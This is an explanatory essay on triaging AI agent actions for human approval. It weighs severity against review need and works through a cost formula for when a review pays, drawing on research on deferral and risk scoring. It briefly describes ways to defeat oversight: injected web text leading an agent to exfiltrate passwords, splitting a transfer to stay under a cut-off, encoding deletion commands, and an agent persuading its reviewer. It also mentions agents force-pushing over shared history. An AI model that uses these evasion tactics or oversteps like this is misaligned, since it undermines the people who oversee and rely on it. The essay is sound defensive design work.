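# Separating severity from review need when triaging AI agent actions for humans

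## Severity, review need and the approval step

Triage sorts the actions an AI agent proposes into those that run at once, those that wait for a person and those that never run. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and then does it, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the term has no settled definition yet, but that agents share this ability to choose and carry out actions. Some agents edit code and run commands on a developer's machine, while others send email, place orders or fill in web forms.

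An agent acts through tool calls. A tool is a function that a developer has made available to the model, such as one that deletes a file, and a tool call is the model's request to run that function on a particular file. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next call. Each tool call is one action, and a long task can take hundreds of them. Every call goes through the harness, so it is a natural place to check actions before they run.

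### The approval prompt

An approval prompt pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses one action. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* illustrates this with a customer-support agent that can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the harness records an interruption instead of running the function, and returns the pending call and the saved state of the run. The application then gets a yes or no from a person and resumes the run where it stopped.

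In OpenAI's example, the user writes "Cancel order 123" and the agent's call to cancel that order waits for approval. The code is the same whether the approval prompt goes to the user or to a member of the shop's staff. The user would only be confirming a request they had just made, while the staff member would be making a new decision about whether this customer may cancel this order.

An agent need not stop all its work while one request waits for approval. In the business system that Pan and Hou (2026) describe in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, the agent carries on with other work, and the harness later resumes the call from a stored copy of its parameters, so that what runs is what the person approved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists some approval prompts that cover a single tool call and others that cover a whole plan. It also notes that LangChain,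 a library for building agents, lets the person edit an action as well as approve or reject it. The range of answers matters because a plain "yes" does not settle every question. In *DelegationBench*, a set of 156 test scenarios about when agents should ask, Pochampally (2026) found that a "yes" resolved simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but mixed questions far less reliably.

### What the terms mean

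Severity is how much harm an action would do if it were wrong or unwanted. Review need is the benefit of having a person review the action, before or after it runs. Severity depends on the action and what it affects, while review need also depends on what the person knows that the agent does not and whether they can respond soon enough to matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) expresses this timing as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for review. When the window is too short, people cannot approve actions individually, however severe those actions are.

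Severity is one factor in review need, because catching a mistake is worth more when the mistake is worse. The dispute is over whether severity can substitute for the other factors.

Authorisation is the extent to which the user or organisation has asked for or permitted the action. It can be unclear even when the agent has all the access it needs. In an example from Anthropic's filing, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent may delete everything in either group, when the user meant only that person's emails from the last month. Reversibility is how completely and easily someone can undo an action. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, the user asks for a clean-up of generated files, and the agent either moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

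A system that sorts actions can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks or sends for review, and a miss is a harmful action that it allows to run. False alarms can cause misses through alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings as the number grows, especially when most are unimportant. Reviewers may then start rubber-stamping, or approving requests without examining them. Someone who has clicked through fifty pointless prompts may well approve a harmful action the same way. A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, since most requests may deserve approval.

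### Where severity and review need come apart

Reading a file in the project the agent is working on usually does no harm and raises no question that a person could usefully answer, so it rates low on both severity and review need.

Suppose the agent is about to drop a table from a production database. The user named the table, and someone has tested the backup by restoring it. Severity is still high because, if the instruction was a mistake, the service breaks until the restore finishes, and any rows written since the backup are lost. But asking for approval would repeat a question the user has already answered. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, counts a fresh request for permission within a scope the user has already confirmed as over-asking. That rule is meant for routine sub-steps, though, and dropping a production table is hardly routine. Anthropic, by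 contrast, lists dropping a production database among the actions where a pause may be worth the friction even if the user's instruction could be read as authorising it. The disagreement is partly about details. An instruction that names the table leaves less to interpret than one that merely could cover it, and an untested backup would change the case again. With the table named and the backup tested, the action *may* need no further review.

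A user might ask an agent to send a harmless message about lunch to "Sam" when the address book lists two people called Sam and either would fit. Only the user can say which one they meant, however much the agent or an expert reviewer checks. The wrong Sam would merely get a puzzling note, so asking can prevent only a little harm. A designer might reasonably let the agent guess, but only asking can rule out the mistake. Pochampally separates such requests for a missing fact from requests for permission, because a bare yes-or-no prompt is the wrong way to ask for a fact. These requests also make false alarms hard to count. If the agent's guess was right, the question delayed a harmless action, even though asking was sensible at the time.

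Severity and review need are both high when an agent is told to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) and force-pushes over shared history. Severity is high because a force-push replaces the shared record of changes with the agent's version and can wipe out colleagues' work. Review need is high because the user may have wanted tidier commits, a better description or some stray files removed, and could quickly say whether they wanted the shared history rewritten.

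An action can also be so severe that it has no review need. Suppose hidden instructions in a web page lead an agent to try to send stored passwords to an unknown address. No informed reviewer would approve this, so asking one is no better than refusing automatically, and it gives a tired reviewer the chance to make a very bad mistake. Such actions call for a hard denial, a rule that always blocks a class of action. For example, Pan and Hou's system, which serves many client organisations from one installation, blocks any action that crosses from one client to another, whatever its risk score.

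| Action | Severity | Review need | Result if severity alone triggers a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Low | Low | Runs |
| Drop a production table that the user named, with a tested backup | High | Low, perhaps none | Prompt |
| Send a harmless message to one of two plausible recipients | Low | Only the user can settle it | Runs on the agent's guess |
| Force-push over shared history after "clean up the PR" | High | High | Prompt |
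| Send stored passwords to an unknown address | Extreme | None: the answer is always no | Prompt, unless a hard denial comes first |

Some benchmarks now vary the context that determines whether an action is appropriate. *AgentBoundary* (2026) contains families of tasks that share the same tools and workflow. In each family, one version keeps all the alarming surface details but supplies the permission or isolated test environment that makes the action appropriate. Pochampally tested ten models on the same calendar edit after an instruction either to move a meeting or only to look for conflicts. The edit would change the calendar in the same way both times, but all ten models were far less willing to make it when told only to look for conflicts.

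### Three ways to decide

**A single score.** The simplest design gives every action one risk score and asks a person when the score reaches a cut-off. Pan and Hou built theirs for a work-order system with 85 tools. Each tool has a base risk of low, medium, high or critical, coded 0 to 3, which the harness adjusts at the moment of the call:

$$\text{risk}_{\text{final}} = \text{clamp}\Big(\text{risk}_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \delta_i,\ 0,\ 3\Big)$$

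Each $\delta_i$ raises or lowers the risk by one level, and the clamp keeps the result on the scale. The risk goes up one level for each of these conditions that applies: the call affects more than ten entities, reaches into a different brand, overwrites published content, handles a batch of more than five items, or has no undo path. It goes down one level if the call affects a single entity and one level if the call stays within the user's own store. Calls with a final risk of high or above require approval, while low-risk and medium-risk calls run at once. Creating one ticket starts at low and stays there. Creating fifty tickets in the user's own store gains two levels and loses one, so it ends at medium and runs without approval. If the fifty tickets are spread over several stores of the same brand, the risk is high and a person has to approve the call.

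All of these adjustments concern harm, but review need also affects the process indirectly. A headquarters role can carry a flag that cancels the cross-brand increase. The flag reflects authorisation and doesn't change how much damage a wrong cross-brand edit would do. Ambiguous names go to a separate routine that ranks the candidates before the risk check, and the agent may pick the likelier store itself. Twenty of the tools require approval, but only 17 have a base risk of high, so at least three require it for some other reason.

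Over four weeks, Pan and Hou counted 23 needless risk increases in 1,247 calls to tools that change data, or 1.84%. This rate makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because most calls had no risk increase at all. They put the average rate of increase at 18.3%. If that applies to the same calls, about 228 had an increase, and about a tenth of those increases were needless. In their example, a headquarters manager's new role still lacked the cross-brand flag, so an authorisation mistake showed up as a risk mistake. They give no count of misses.

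Tiered approval is a variant of the same idea. The AWS guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets low-risk, reversible actions run, lets medium-risk ones run but notifies the operator, and holds high-risk or irreversible ones for approval. It also recommends that the human queue hold "the genuinely ambiguous cases". The two recommendations conflict over the named table, which is high-risk but not ambiguous.

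One approach is to rate severity and review need (or something close to it) separately, then combine the two ratings with a rule. NIST received over 80 substantive comments on agent security in March 2026, and *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) found that they repeatedly called for human oversight to scale with autonomy and stakes. Microsoft added uncertainty as a second reason for review. In its comment, it proposed sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers and deciding the rest automatically, and cited the AI Approvals feature of Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, as an example. OpenAI's guide has a similar rule for cybersecurity work, which is to deny anything out of scope and then pause for "ambiguous or high-risk actions."

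If the severity cut-off stays the same, adding "or uncertain" to the approval rule can only add prompts. The action on the named table still goes to a person, and now the message to Sam does too. If the rule instead requires an action to be both severe and uncertain, the force-push is the only action still sent for approval among those in the table that call for a decision. Rating severity and uncertainty separately therefore does not by itself reduce reviewers' work. Uncertainty is also narrower than review need, since an agent can be confident and wrong, or unsure about something the reviewer cannot resolve either.

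*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and leaves the remaining actions to a person. It classifies actions by reversibility and impact. Both concern harm, and neither indicates whether the user asked for the action, so having two dimensions is not enough to separate severity from review need.

**A direct decision.** Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, do without a severity score. They object that a safe-or-unsafe label runs together two things, whether an action is harmful in itself and whether it suits the user's context. They trained a small model to take in the task, the steps so far, any note on the user's preferences and the proposed action, and to output execute, ask or refuse. If refuse is the likeliest output, it stands. Otherwise the system takes the probabilities of execute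 and ask, $p_E$ and $p_A$, and runs the action only if

$$\frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A} \ge \tau$$

where the operator sets the threshold $\tau$. On 1,436 test steps the model chose correctly 91.0% of the time. It asked about 5.1% of the actions that it should have run, and ran 5.0% of those that it should have asked about. On an email service that was absent from its training, accuracy fell to 85.4% and needless asking rose to 16.5%. Two language models produced the labels and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the test set, so these figures measure agreement with a labelling scheme, not harm prevented. The stakes have not quite gone away, either. The threshold that best balanced the two errors was 0.38 for a ticketing service and 0.78 for a password manager, which amounts to a severity setting for a whole service.

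When a model decides directly whether to act, it is hard to tell what caused a wrong decision. In Pochampally's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human annotators most often, at 73.4%. Yet in each of the 12 pairs of scenarios meant to differ only in their stakes, it acted equally often in both scenarios. A separate severity rating would make that fault easier to find. It might not fix it, because either the severity rating or the review-need rating could be wrong, and somebody still has to write the rule that combines them.

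For the same number of prompts, does a system that rates severity and review need separately let fewer harmful actions run than one that uses a single score with a well-chosen cut-off, or one in which a model chooses directly whether to allow, ask or block? If not, is a severity rating still useful for other decisions, such as who should review an action, how quickly, and which unreviewed actions to check afterwards?

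## Calculating when a person's review is worth its cost

Part of the choice between one score and two depends on arithmetic. A review is worth having when it prevents enough of the harm from wrong actions to justify the reviewer's time. Writing out both quantities shows where severity enters the calculation.

### The value of one review

Take an action that will run unless the system sends it to a person first. Six quantities matter:

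- $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, meaning that the user or organisation would not want it if they understood it.
- $L$ is the loss from a wrong action, counting only what is left after any recovery.
- $d$ is the reviewer's catch rate, the chance that they stop the action if it is wrong.
- $f$ is the chance that they refuse the action if it is good.
- $B$ is the benefit lost when they refuse a good action.
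- $c$ is the cost of the review itself in time, delay and attention.

Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the reviewer still misses some wrong actions, which leaves $p(1-d)L$, and refuses some good ones, which costs $(1-p)fB$. The review also costs $c$ whatever the answer. The value of the review, $V$, is the difference:

$$V = pL - \big[\,p(1-d)L + (1-p)fB + c\,\big] = p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,B - c$$

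The review pays when $V$ is above zero, which is the same as saying

$$p > \frac{c + fB}{dL + fB}$$

Severity affects only $L$, and other reasons for asking a person affect other terms. Clear authorisation lowers $p$. A reviewer's $d$ is higher when they know something the agent doesn't, and when they have enough time to use that knowledge. In the earlier example of the lunch message and the two Sams, $p$ is about a half and the user's $d$ is close to 1, but $L$ is so small that the question is barely worth the interruption. An action that can go wrong in several ways needs a separate $pdL$ term for each, since a reviewer who would spot a wrong recipient may miss a wrong attachment.

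### Two actions and one reviewer

Suppose each review costs \$10 (about five minutes of someone paid \$120 an hour) and reviewers never refuse a good action, so $f = 0$. Action A is a well-rehearsed change to a payments database. Only one such change in 10,000 goes wrong, but a failure would cost \$100,000. Action B sends a discount code to a customer list that the agent had to guess. The agent guesses wrong one time in five, and a mistake costs \$2,000.

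| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if wrong, $L$ | \$100,000 | \$2,000 |
| Chance of being wrong, $p$ | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss without review, $pL$ | \$10 | \$400 |
| Loss prevented if $d = 0.5$ | \$5 | \$200 |
| Value of review, $V$ | −\$5 | \$190 |
| Loss prevented if $d = 0.136$ | \$1.36 | \$54.40 |
| Value of review, $V$ | −\$8.64 | \$44.40 |

Action B is the one to review, even though it is only a fiftieth as severe as action A. The lower catch rate, 13.6%, comes from an experiment discussed later, in the section on what people catch when asked to approve actions. At that rate, the value of reviewing B falls by three-quarters, but the review is still worth its cost unless the catch rate drops below 2.5%. For action A, even a perfect reviewer would prevent just \$10 of expected loss, exactly what the review costs. If reviewers sometimes refused good actions, reviewing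 A would be worth even less, because nearly every action like A is a good one.

No cut-off on $L$ can select action B for review without also selecting A. How much this matters depends on how common each kind of action is. If an agent takes one of each, a cut-off low enough to catch both wastes only \$5. If it takes 1,000 actions like A and ten like B, a cut-off of \$10,000 means spending \$10,000 to review the A actions, which prevents \$5,000 of expected loss but does nothing about the \$4,000 expected loss from the B actions. With a cut-off of \$1,000, a person reviews everything, for a net loss of \$3,100. Reviewing only the B actions would gain \$1,900.

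A severity cut-off works when $p$ and $d$ hardly vary, because the rule then reduces to reviewing whenever $L > c/(pd)$. It also works if $p$ falls as $L$ rises, but slowly enough that $pdL$ keeps rising. It fails in the example because $L$ rises by a factor of 50 from B to A while $p$ falls by a factor of 2,000. Organisations that rehearse and test their most dangerous operations will tend to produce that pattern, whereas an agent that rarely meets dangerous operations and handles them badly will produce the opposite one. A designer would have to measure which pattern applies.

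### Earlier forms of the rule

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarise this approach as charging a constant cost $c$ for each case passed on, so the system should answer only if its confidence is at least $1-c$. This is the formula above when every error has a cost of 1 and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

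*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses the term **selective classification** for a system that decides some cases itself and passes on the rest. It describes such a system by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and risk is its average loss on those cases. For an agent, coverage would be the share of actions that run without a person, and risk the average harm per action among them. Lowering risk usually reduces coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that a learner required to make no errors may have to decline to decide every case, even when a perfect rule exists. This happens even with rules as simple as straight-line boundaries, if the data are unfavourable. Similarly, a policy that no harmful action may ever run unreviewed could result in a person reviewing everything.

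Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the operator choose a target error rate instead of stating costs. Their method ranks cases by the network's confidence and searches for a cut-off that keeps the error rate below the target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 1% while the network still answered more than 78% of cases. They preferred a target because meaningful costs are often hard to state, as for an autopilot deciding when to disengage. But their error rate counts every error equally. Applied to agents, such a target would send the message to Sam to a person because the agent is wrong half the time, even though the mistake would do almost no harm. A cut-off on $p$ alone therefore has the opposite fault to a cut-off on $L$ alone, which ignores how likely an error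 is.

**Learning to defer** accounts for the reviewer's actual errors instead of applying a constant penalty for passing a case on. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced it with the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. Ordinary rejection, which uses the constant penalty, would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even though its prediction is uncertain. The paper proves that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

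Researchers tested learning to defer on criminal-justice and health records, with a second model standing in for the human reviewer. In one test, they flipped 30% of the stand-in's answers on a subgroup, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The system that had learned to defer sent the stand-in fewer cases from that subgroup and more from the rest. The best combinations beat both the stand-in and a model working alone. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine on average can still be worth consulting, if the system has learned which cases the reviewer judges better. The result would be more convincing with real people, whose errors are unlikely to follow one simple rule.

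Mozannar and Sontag show that if all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine. An approval prompt fits this description. The chance of a bad outcome is $p$ without review and $p(1-d) + (1-p)f$ with it, so review is better when $pd > (1-p)f$. This is the value formula with $L = B = 1$ and $c = 0$. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a separate penalty for asking that varies by case.

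It can be a mistake to train the model first and decide afterwards when it should defer, because a limited model does better to concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. But training the model and the deferral rule together is difficult. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the early training objectives lacked realizable consistency, so they could miss a perfect combination of model and deferral rule even when one was available. Learning to defer also requires examples with both the expert's decision and the right answer. An agent's approval log contains thousands of decisions, but often no record of which approved actions were mistakes.

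**Value of information** comes from decision theory and is the most general of these ideas. Information is worth as much as it improves the decision, so an answer that could not change the decision is worth nothing. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that may ask the user a question. The agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want and calculates the expected result of acting at once. It then simulates the possible answers to each question and calculates the expected result of acting after each answer. The agent asks a question only if the expected gain from asking exceeds a cost per question.

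Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One task mixed guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. With a small penalty per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence cut-off. That comparison is relevant here because a confidence cut-off doesn't account for the stakes.

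The cost $c$ can be estimated from what the person is likely to be doing. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes a system that decides when to interrupt someone about an email. It estimates the person's current activity from evidence such as their calendar and typing, then averages the cost of an interruption over the possibilities. It sends the alert only if the expected loss from delaying the message is larger than that average cost. The same request can therefore be worth sending to someone who is catching up on email but not to someone who is writing. Combining several messages in one alert can also make an interruption worthwhile when no single message would.

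Value of information exposes a gap in the formula for $V$ as well. It compares a new piece of information with the best decision available without it, whereas $V$ compares review only with letting the action run. The system could also refuse outright, at an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Review beats refusal only if

$$(1-p)(1-f)B - p(1-d)L - c > 0$$

For the agent that tries to send stored passwords to an unknown address, if $p = 0.999$, $L$ is \$100,000, $d$ is 0.5 and the benefit in the rare legitimate case is \$1,000, then $V$ is nearly \$50,000. A hard denial is still better than review, because a reviewer who misses half of such actions leaves an expected loss of about \$50,000, while refusing has an expected cost of \$1. Action B needs the same check. At a catch rate of 0.5, review is the best choice only if a correct mailing is worth more than \$262.50. Otherwise the system should refuse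 to send it.

Recent work on language models puts severity back into Chow's rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume that the person always decides correctly and show that an agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least $1 - c/L$. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a chance $r_H$ that an error remains after review, and concludes that no single confidence cut-off suits fields whose errors have different consequences. In the symbols used here, the rules differ only in what they hold fixed:

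| Rule | Assumptions | Ask a person when |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Every error costs 1; the reviewer is perfect | $p > c$ |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | The reviewer is perfect | $p > c/L$ |
| *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* | Review leaves a known chance of error | $p > r_H + c/L$ |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Every error costs 1; asking is free | $pd > (1-p)f$ |
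| The formula for $V$ | None of these | $pdL > (1-p)fB + c$ |

Deciding case by case may still be a poor way to use a person's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared a value-of-information test on each request with a policy trained to work within a fixed number of interruptions. At equal expected cost, the trained policy scored 3.0 to 4.2 reward points higher. This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because the test measured a question's value by how much it would raise the agent's confidence in its best guess and did not account for how bad a wrong guess would be.

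### The case for a single score

A rule such as "anything that could cost over \$10,000 goes to a person" is easy for staff to learn and for an auditor to check against a log. Finer schemes need more upkeep, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that a classifier with too many distinctions becomes a maintenance burden. But the simple rule still depends on estimates of $p$ and $d$. With a review cost of \$10, a cut-off of \$10,000 is right only if $pd$ is about 0.001 for every action. Whoever chose the cut-off assumed that figure, probably without knowing it, and the auditor has nowhere to look it up. If the system records $p$, $d$, $L$ and $c$ separately, someone can at least find out after an incident which of them was wrong.

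A single risk score can also be hard to audit when the question it answers is unclear. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a guard for coding agents that scores each action's risk from 0 to 100 and sends actions above a cut-off to a person. Turan also used a language model to simulate three reviewers, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, and had each label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, and Turan did not test whether they would agree more if asked about likelihood and harm separately.

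With the costs Turan assigned to each kind of error, the lowest-cost policy was to send almost everything to a person. This result reflects the test set more than the severity scores, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. By Turan's cost table, letting all of them run would cost about 14.5 units per action, while sending all of them to a perfect reviewer would cost 0.6. For future work, Turan suggests escalating by the expected benefit of review instead of by risk alone.

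The better argument for acting on severity is that $p$ is hard to estimate for rare disasters. Action A becomes worth reviewing once $p$ exceeds 0.0002, only twice the assumed value. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below that threshold, an organisation would need about 15,000 similar actions in a row without a mistake. If the possible loss were \$100 million, the threshold would be one in five million, and nobody could collect the evidence. It is then reasonable to ignore the estimate of $p$ and act on severity, choosing between review and refusal based on whether a reviewer would recognise the mistake.

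This argument doesn't apply to less severe actions. Reviewing action B is worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.01, and its true value is 0.2. A few dozen logged mailings would be enough to show that $p$ is above the threshold. Scoring actions by severity alone leaves out this evidence where it is easy to get. A sensible design might therefore set a severity level above which $p$ no longer affects the decision, and use the formula for less severe actions.

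An agent's own estimate of $p$ is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, from families such as Qwen3.5 and GPT-5, on decisions such as loan approvals, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. One small model learned the arithmetic from worked examples, and then made almost perfect escalation decisions when given the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, it made one up and got about 84% of the decisions right.

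Telling a model about the stakes can also distort its estimate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for the chance that a patch would fail its tests, once treating both kinds of error as equally bad and once treating accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. The patch and the evidence were identical, so the probability should have stayed the same, but it changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral's model reported the exact decision threshold from the prompt as its probability 37 times, but never did so in the matching cases without that threshold.

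These shifts raised costs. Under the tenfold penalty, the reviewers' own decisions cost between 1.4 and 3.7 units per pair of patches, while rejecting everything would have cost 1. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities given under equal costs and applied the tenfold penalty in ordinary code, which reduced costs to between 1.0 and 1.13. This is a strong reason to estimate $p$ without mentioning $L$ and multiply afterwards. Still, no version did better than rejecting every patch. Half of the patches were bad by design, which makes approval unattractive under such a penalty. For one of the four systems, the shift was also not clearly distinguishable from its ordinary variation between identical requests.

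An agent's errors may also be correlated. Suppose it misreads an instruction and makes 500 wrong price changes at \$20 each. If the chance of the misreading is 1% and the catch rate is 0.5, reviewing one change in isolation prevents an expected loss of 10 cents. Reviewing the first change and stopping the rest if it is wrong prevents an expected loss of \$50, well above the \$10 cost of the review. Reviewing a plan or a first example is therefore more useful when errors are correlated. Scoring the severity of each change separately would also miss the problem, because each one is a \$20 action. Pan and Hou's risk score partly addresses this by adding a level for large batches.

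Errors can also spread into later work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a harm per unreviewed action that grows as the share of unreviewed actions rises. Partial review can be best under this assumption, whereas without such growth the best policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the average expected harm exceeds the cost of a review. In one illustrative example, the lowest-cost policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when expected harm is about a third of the review cost, and 8% when it is 0.8 of the review cost. The model gives the share of actions to review but does not identify which ones. The calculation for a single action can account for spreading errors by including the later damage in $L$.

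Correlated errors between the agent and the reviewer are a worse problem. If both rely on the same misleading document, the reviewer will tend to approve the very actions the agent got wrong. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would then be too high, and the overestimate would not show up in either kind of score.

$p$ is hardest to estimate when there is an attacker. Past frequencies are a poor guide to an action that someone has designed to look routine, and text the attacker controls may directly influence the estimate. The effect of deleting a database is harder to disguise than the reason for it, so severity deserves extra weight wherever untrusted text could have influenced the agent. But attackers can sometimes disguise severity too. Turan's test set included deletion commands hidden in encoded text, which a severity rater must decode before it can rate them. An attacker who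 knows the cut-off can also stay below it by splitting a \$100,000 transfer into a hundred transfers of \$1,000.

### When the score already means expected loss

Many risk scores are presented as probability times harm, $pL$, and most of the objection to severity cut-offs does not apply to them. Action A scores \$10 and action B scores \$400, so B correctly comes first. If the catch rate $d$ and the review cost $c$ are the same for every action and $f$ is zero, the right cut-off is $c/d$, and a separate rating of review need would add nothing to the decision. The cut-off is \$20 when $d = 0.5$ and about \$74 when $d = 0.136$.

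The value of a review also depends on how likely the reviewer is to catch a mistake. Suppose a review costs \$10. If an agent's statistical analysis has an expected loss of \$400, but its flaw is so subtle that a reviewer would find it only 2% of the time, review prevents an expected loss of \$8. If a payment has an expected loss of \$40, and the agent is unsure which of two suppliers the user meant, the user might catch a mistake 90% of the time. Review would then prevent an expected loss of \$36. Only the payment is worth reviewing, even though the analysis has ten times the expected loss.

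The catch rate may also change when the cut-off moves. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for testing when business agents should hand over their work, points out that a routing policy sends people a selected set of cases. A more selective policy may send them harder cases, so their success rate under the old policy may not hold under the new one. The catch rate also changes when reviewers tire, which is part of the question of how many actions to send.

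Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size also discards information that is useful after the decision to review. An expected loss of \$400 could be a one-in-five chance of losing \$2,000 or a one-in-250 chance of losing \$100,000. A colleague could handle the first, while the second might justify a specialist, a backup or a trial run. A system can still sort its queue by $V$, which is also a single number, as long as it keeps the estimates used to calculate it.

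## Rating how much harm an action could do

A severity rating estimates $L$, the loss if an action turns out to be wrong. The rater assumes nobody wanted the action, then estimates what it would take to repair the damage and how much would remain. The rater should first find out what the action does, then rate its effects, then adjust the rating for the particular case.

### Finding out what the action does

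The text of a tool call may show little of its effect. The command `./publish.sh && rm -rf build` runs a script and then deletes a folder, but you have to open the script to learn that it also uploads the project's code to another server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode, the automated reviewer for the coding agent Claude Code, handles this. If the agent writes a file and then runs it, the reviewer judges the file's contents. It treats commands joined by `&&` as one action. If a script assembles a command from pieces, it judges the finished command.

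The damage can also depend on the state of the system. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits, so it may do no harm or destroy a day's work, depending on the project. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer now gets the repository's current status before judging such a command. Business software can offer a dry run instead. In Pan and Hou's work-order system, 25 of the 85 tools can show beforehand what a call would change.

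A rater should not rely on the agent for these facts. Anthropic lists honest mistakes about an action's reach among the causes of dangerous actions, as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. A rater that relies on the agent's explanation will repeat the mistake. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer, mainly so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision.

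Names can also mislead a rater. In *WebGuard* (2025), Zheng, Liao and colleagues asked trained annotators to label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as SAFE, LOW or HIGH risk, then tested models on the same task. In one of their examples, a model rated a "Checkout" button HIGH, although clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order.

### Rating reversibility, reach, sensitivity and destination

Four questions cover most of the harm an action could do: whether someone can undo it and how difficult that would be, how many people or systems it affects, how sensitive the data is, and who will be able to see that data afterwards. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the first three to rate 6,108 tools.

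The last question matters most when data leaves the system. A git push uploads code to another copy of a repository, and auto mode now checks whether that copy is public, private or trusted. Suppose the script above pushes a company's internal code:

| | To the team's private repository | To a public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The team can revert the change | Strangers may already have copied the code |
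| Reach | The team | Anyone |
| Sensitivity | Internal source code | Internal source code |
| Destination | People who already have access | People who should not have it |

If two actions differ only in destination, but the destination also affects reach and reversibility, adding four separate scores would count one difference three times. It is better to describe the whole outcome and match it to an example on an anchored scale, which ties its levels to concrete cases.

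| Scale | Bottom | Between | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, three levels | Typing a review without submitting it | Adding an item to a cart | Sending an email; deleting an account |
| Li and colleagues, five levels | Read-only, nothing sensitive | Level 3: reading sensitive data or making lasting changes | Large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe privacy loss |
| Anthropic, 0 to 10 | Overwriting a scratch file | 7: deleting rows from a production database | Leaking a company's entire source code |

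Anthropic's bottom anchor is local and fully reversible, and its top anchor is company-wide and irreversible. Neither helps much with rating an outage that stops the whole company for an hour but leaves no lasting damage. An organisation can fill such gaps with its own past incidents. It should also attach a range of monetary losses to each level, because the formula for $V$ uses an amount of money, not a rating such as 7.

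### Adjusting for context and quantity

Li and colleagues rated tools without considering particular calls, so their levels can only be a starting point. A deletion tool has the same level whether it deletes a disposable cache file or `thesis_final.docx`, the two files used in one family of Pochampally's scenarios.

The same command can do more harm in one context than in another. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) edited records of agents at work to change one source of risk but not the task. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original and an intensive-care monitor in the edited version. Their list of risk sources also includes how many other people or systems depend on the thing affected, which a count of directly affected items would miss. For example, a mistake in a company-wide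 email template spreads much further than one in a personal draft.

Pan and Hou's additive score is a worked example for quantity. Its levels run from 0 (low) to 3 (critical), and calls at 2 or above need approval. Each call below loses one level because it stays within the user's own store.

| Call | Base | Other adjustments | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create one ticket | 0 | −1 single item | 0, low |
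| Create 50 tickets in one call | 0 | +1 over ten items, +1 batch | 1, medium |
| Create 5,000 tickets in one call | 0 | +1 over ten items, +1 batch | 1, medium |
| Create 50 tickets in 50 calls | 0 | −1 single item, each time | 0, low, each time |
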